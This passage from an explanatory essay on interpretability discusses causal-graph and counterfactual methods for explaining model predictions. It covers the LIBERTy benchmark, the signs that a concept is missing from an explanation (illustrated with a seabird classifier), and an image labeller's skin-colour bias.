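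Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) present the closest recent successor to Sani and colleagues' method, designed for language models, in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. They have the model propose concepts, label texts with them and write chains of altered texts, and then learn a causal graph from the results. They assume full mediation, meaning that the listed concepts mediate the text's entire effect on the prediction, which rules out a missing concept by assumption. They acknowledge that another run might produce a more comprehensive list.

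The results suggest that the lists of concepts may be incomplete. In a task with three possible diseases, the concepts that the graph identified as direct causes predicted Gemini-2-Flash's own diagnosis 67 percent of the time, compared with an average of 61 percent for other sets of concepts and 33 percent for guessing. If the concepts mediated everything, a good enough model should predict the diagnosis almost perfectly from them. However, part of the shortfall could come from errors in the concept labels or from the simple regression used for the test.

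### A benchmark with known effects

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid the uncertainty about true effects by writing the causal model themselves. Their three data sets concern disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence against nurses. Equations determine the value of each concept, and GPT-4o turns the values into a text, using a randomly chosen persona and template. To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, update the concepts it affects, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

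The best explanation method retrieved existing texts that had the desired concept value and were otherwise similar to the original, measuring similarity with a fine-tuned model's internal representations. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered 74 percent of pairs of effects correctly. Asking a language model to edit the text did much worse, with an error of 0.55 and 49 percent of pairs ordered correctly. Earlier research on CEBaB, where humans wrote the edits, had found that editing with a language model did better than retrieval. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editing well but don't capture how a change in one concept should affect the others.

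The personas and templates are unlisted influences on the text, but they are chosen independently of the concepts, so they can't systematically give a concept false credit. The main experiments don't hide any of the other concepts, so the benchmark has not yet been used to test how well explanation methods work when one is missing. Researchers could easily adapt it for this, since the equations give the correct answer whichever concept is hidden. Matching on internal representations might do well in such a test, because the representations can include concepts that nobody listed.

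### Detecting a gap without naming it

A missing concept can leave three kinds of trace. One is the two-headed arrow in Sani and colleagues' graphs. This arrow appears only if the missing concept is related to a listed one and the list contains something like the horizontal bars. If the network also responded to the photograph's brightness, and brightness was unrelated to the birds, the graph would show no trace of it.

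Unexplained variation in the scores would reveal the brightness. In the seabird example, wings leave 38 percent of the variation unexplained. A trained network adds no randomness, so this variation must come from the photographs. Bahadori and Heckerman's residual network and Gao and Chen's pseudo-concepts both pick up variation of this kind. But unexplained variation doesn't always mean that a concept is missing. The list might record wings only as long or short when the network responds to their exact length, or the concepts might interact in a way that the regression omits.

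The remaining sign of an unmeasured concept is a disagreement between two estimates of the same effect. Comparing photographs gives an effect of 0.72 for wings, while editing only the wings gives 0.3. If the comparison properly adjusts for every listed concept, the difference suggests that a concept is missing from the list.

None of these traces identifies water as the unmeasured concept. Suppose the network had responded to webbed feet instead, and webbed feet were as common among long-winged birds as water is now. The table of wings and scores would be the same, so no one could distinguish the two networks by analyzing it. Pseudo-concepts contain more information, but they are unnamed columns of numbers, and a column that tracks water will also track webbed feet if the two usually appear together.

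To tell which of two concepts that appear together affects a prediction, someone has to think of both and then either label photographs that show one without the other or create some by editing. Sani and colleagues describe an informal case in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". The change suggested that skin colour affected the label, but the person who made the edit already suspected this.
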